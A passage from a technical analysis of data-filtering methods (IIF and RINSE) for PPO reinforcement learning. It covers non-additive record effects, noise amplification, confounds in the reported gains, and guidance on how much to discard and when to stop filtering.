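Suppose a car is approaching a bend. The policy steers at 0°, the best angle is 6°, and the return is 10 minus the error in degrees. Most records in the buffer raise the angle, and training on those alone would move it to 11°. The other two records are identical, and each lowers it by 4°, so training on the full buffer moves it to 3°.

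| Records removed | Final angle | Return | Return predicted by adding single effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3° | 7 | 7 |
| Either one of the two | 7° | 9 | 9 |
| Both | 11° | 5 | 11 |

Each of the two records is harmful, because removing either one alone raises the return from 7 to 9. Removing both lowers it to 5. Adding the two individual effects would predict a return of 11, which is above the maximum of 10. The records are redundant, so removing one gives nearly all the improvement that removal can give. The other then becomes useful because it keeps the policy from overshooting.

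IIF would give both records negative scores, because raising the angle from 0° improves the return and both records pull the angle down. RINSE would also give both records negative scores at 3°. With $p$ or $\rho$ at 100%, both methods would remove both records, while removing half of the negative records would leave one.

Hu and colleagues suggest that this non-additivity is the likely reason removing all negative records gave lower final returns and less stable training. Liu and colleagues similarly found that removing 50% or 100% of the negative records on HalfCheetah gave a lower final return than no filtering. Neither experiment isolates the cause, and at least two other mechanisms could produce the same result.

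Removing records with negative scores can amplify noise near the end of training. Suppose the policy has a single parameter and is already as good as it can be, so the true gradient is zero. Each of 2,048 records has a gradient of +1 or −1 by chance. The mean will typically be about 0.022 in one direction, say upwards. All the records with −1 then have negative scores. Removing them raises the mean to 1, which amplifies the noise 45 times. Removing only 12.5% of these negative records raises the mean to about 0.09, four times the original. With many parameters the effect is weaker, because most of each record's gradient is unrelated to the mean, and PPO's clipping or KL penalty limits the damage.

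The other is exploration. A local filter scores exploratory records as harmful, as in the door example, and a strict filter removes nearly all of them. This could also explain why removing all negative records worked well in the single-round tests but less well over full runs, since those tests measured the return before any later learning.

### What the gains prove

A higher return shows that the filter is useful, but many of its individual scores can still be wrong. Suppose it discards 100 records, of which 60 each lower the return by 0.01 and 40 each raise it by 0.01. If these effects add up, discarding the records raises the return by 0.2, even though 40 of the 100 decisions were mistakes. On Ant, RINSE's peak return was more than twice that of standard PPO, yet its scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with the results of retraining.

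The random filter shows that the choice of records matters, but it doesn't explain why. Records with the most negative scores also tend to have large gradients, so removing them may help simply by making updates less erratic. A filter that drops the records with the largest gradients, whatever their direction, would test this. Neither paper includes one, although the planted-word experiment showed that gradient size can do as well as a targeted score.

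RINSE trains on each window twice, but this should give it little advantage because going back to the saved policy discards the updates from the first pass. If RINSE removed nothing and repeated the same training, it should end up close to where the first pass did. The second pass may still differ in other ways, since the optimizer's running averages or the value network might keep something from the first, and Liu and colleagues don't say whether they restore them. On Ant, the second pass took 5.5 seconds per round and the first took 17.7, although the filter leaves most of the records in place. On LunarLander, the second pass took longer than the first. The two passes may therefore differ in more than the number of records, though extra logging could also explain the slower first pass on Ant.

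Going back and retraining without removing anything would isolate the effect of removal. Liu and colleagues don't report this test, because they treat discarding nothing as standard PPO. They plot a random filter that discards the same share as RINSE, but they don't say whether they also go back and retrain with it, and they leave it out of their table of data and time.

The test would be most useful on Ant, which had the largest gain. Every discard share from 5% to 100% did much better there than no filtering. This could mean that a few records cause most of the harm and the task tolerates heavy filtering, or that retraining helps regardless of which records are left out. Standard PPO may also have had room to improve. Liu and colleagues tried KL penalties from 0 to 5 and chose the one that worked best for standard PPO. On Ant that was 5, so a stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap.

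Liu and colleagues picked the discard share that worked best for IIF and used it for both methods, and they didn't tune the maximum window length. RINSE's lead over IIF in data use therefore does not come from more careful tuning. However, the RINSE paper shares four authors with the IIF paper, so it is not an independent replication of IIF.

### How much to remove, and when to stop

Discarding about 10% of the negative records is a reasonable starting point. On Ant and HalfCheetah, 10% to 20% worked best, and on the more complex tasks in Hu and colleagues' experiments, the best shares were 6.25% and 12.5%. Small tasks with many near-duplicate records, such as FrozenLake, can tolerate 50%. Removing all negative responses worked for detoxifying GPT-Neo, and I-PPO does the same on reasoning tasks, but neither result shows that a smaller share would have been worse. The share should be chosen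 on different seeds from those used to report the result.

One round is the sensible default window because scoring is fast and requires no second pass. RINSE makes more sense when experience is slow to collect. On Ant, collecting a buffer took 1.5 seconds, and the rest of a RINSE round took 39 seconds, compared with 18 for standard PPO. With the reported 25% saving in rounds, RINSE would save time only if collecting a buffer took more than 46 seconds. That corresponds to fewer than about 90 environment steps per second, or an even lower rate if the round count doesn't already include the extra buffer for each window. A physical robot might be that slow, unlike a fast simulator.

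Filtering should stop or become gentler when the buffer no longer gives a reliable gradient direction. Once noise dominates the scores near convergence, removing a fixed share of the negatively scored records means choosing them almost arbitrarily. One way to detect this is to split the rollouts into two random halves and compare their mean gradients. If the gradients point in unrelated directions, the buffer contains too little signal to identify harmful records. This check cannot detect errors that both halves share.

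Repeating the single-round test every ten rounds or so can detect some of those errors. The test trains two policies from the same starting policy, one on the full buffer and one on the filtered buffer, and compares their returns on fresh rollouts. If the policy trained on the filtered buffer does worse several times in a row, one should switch off the filter. Each test requires a second optimization pass and enough rollouts to tell the two policies apart. It measures only immediate return, so it would still miss harm from lost exploration. Neither paper tests a rule for when to stop filtering.
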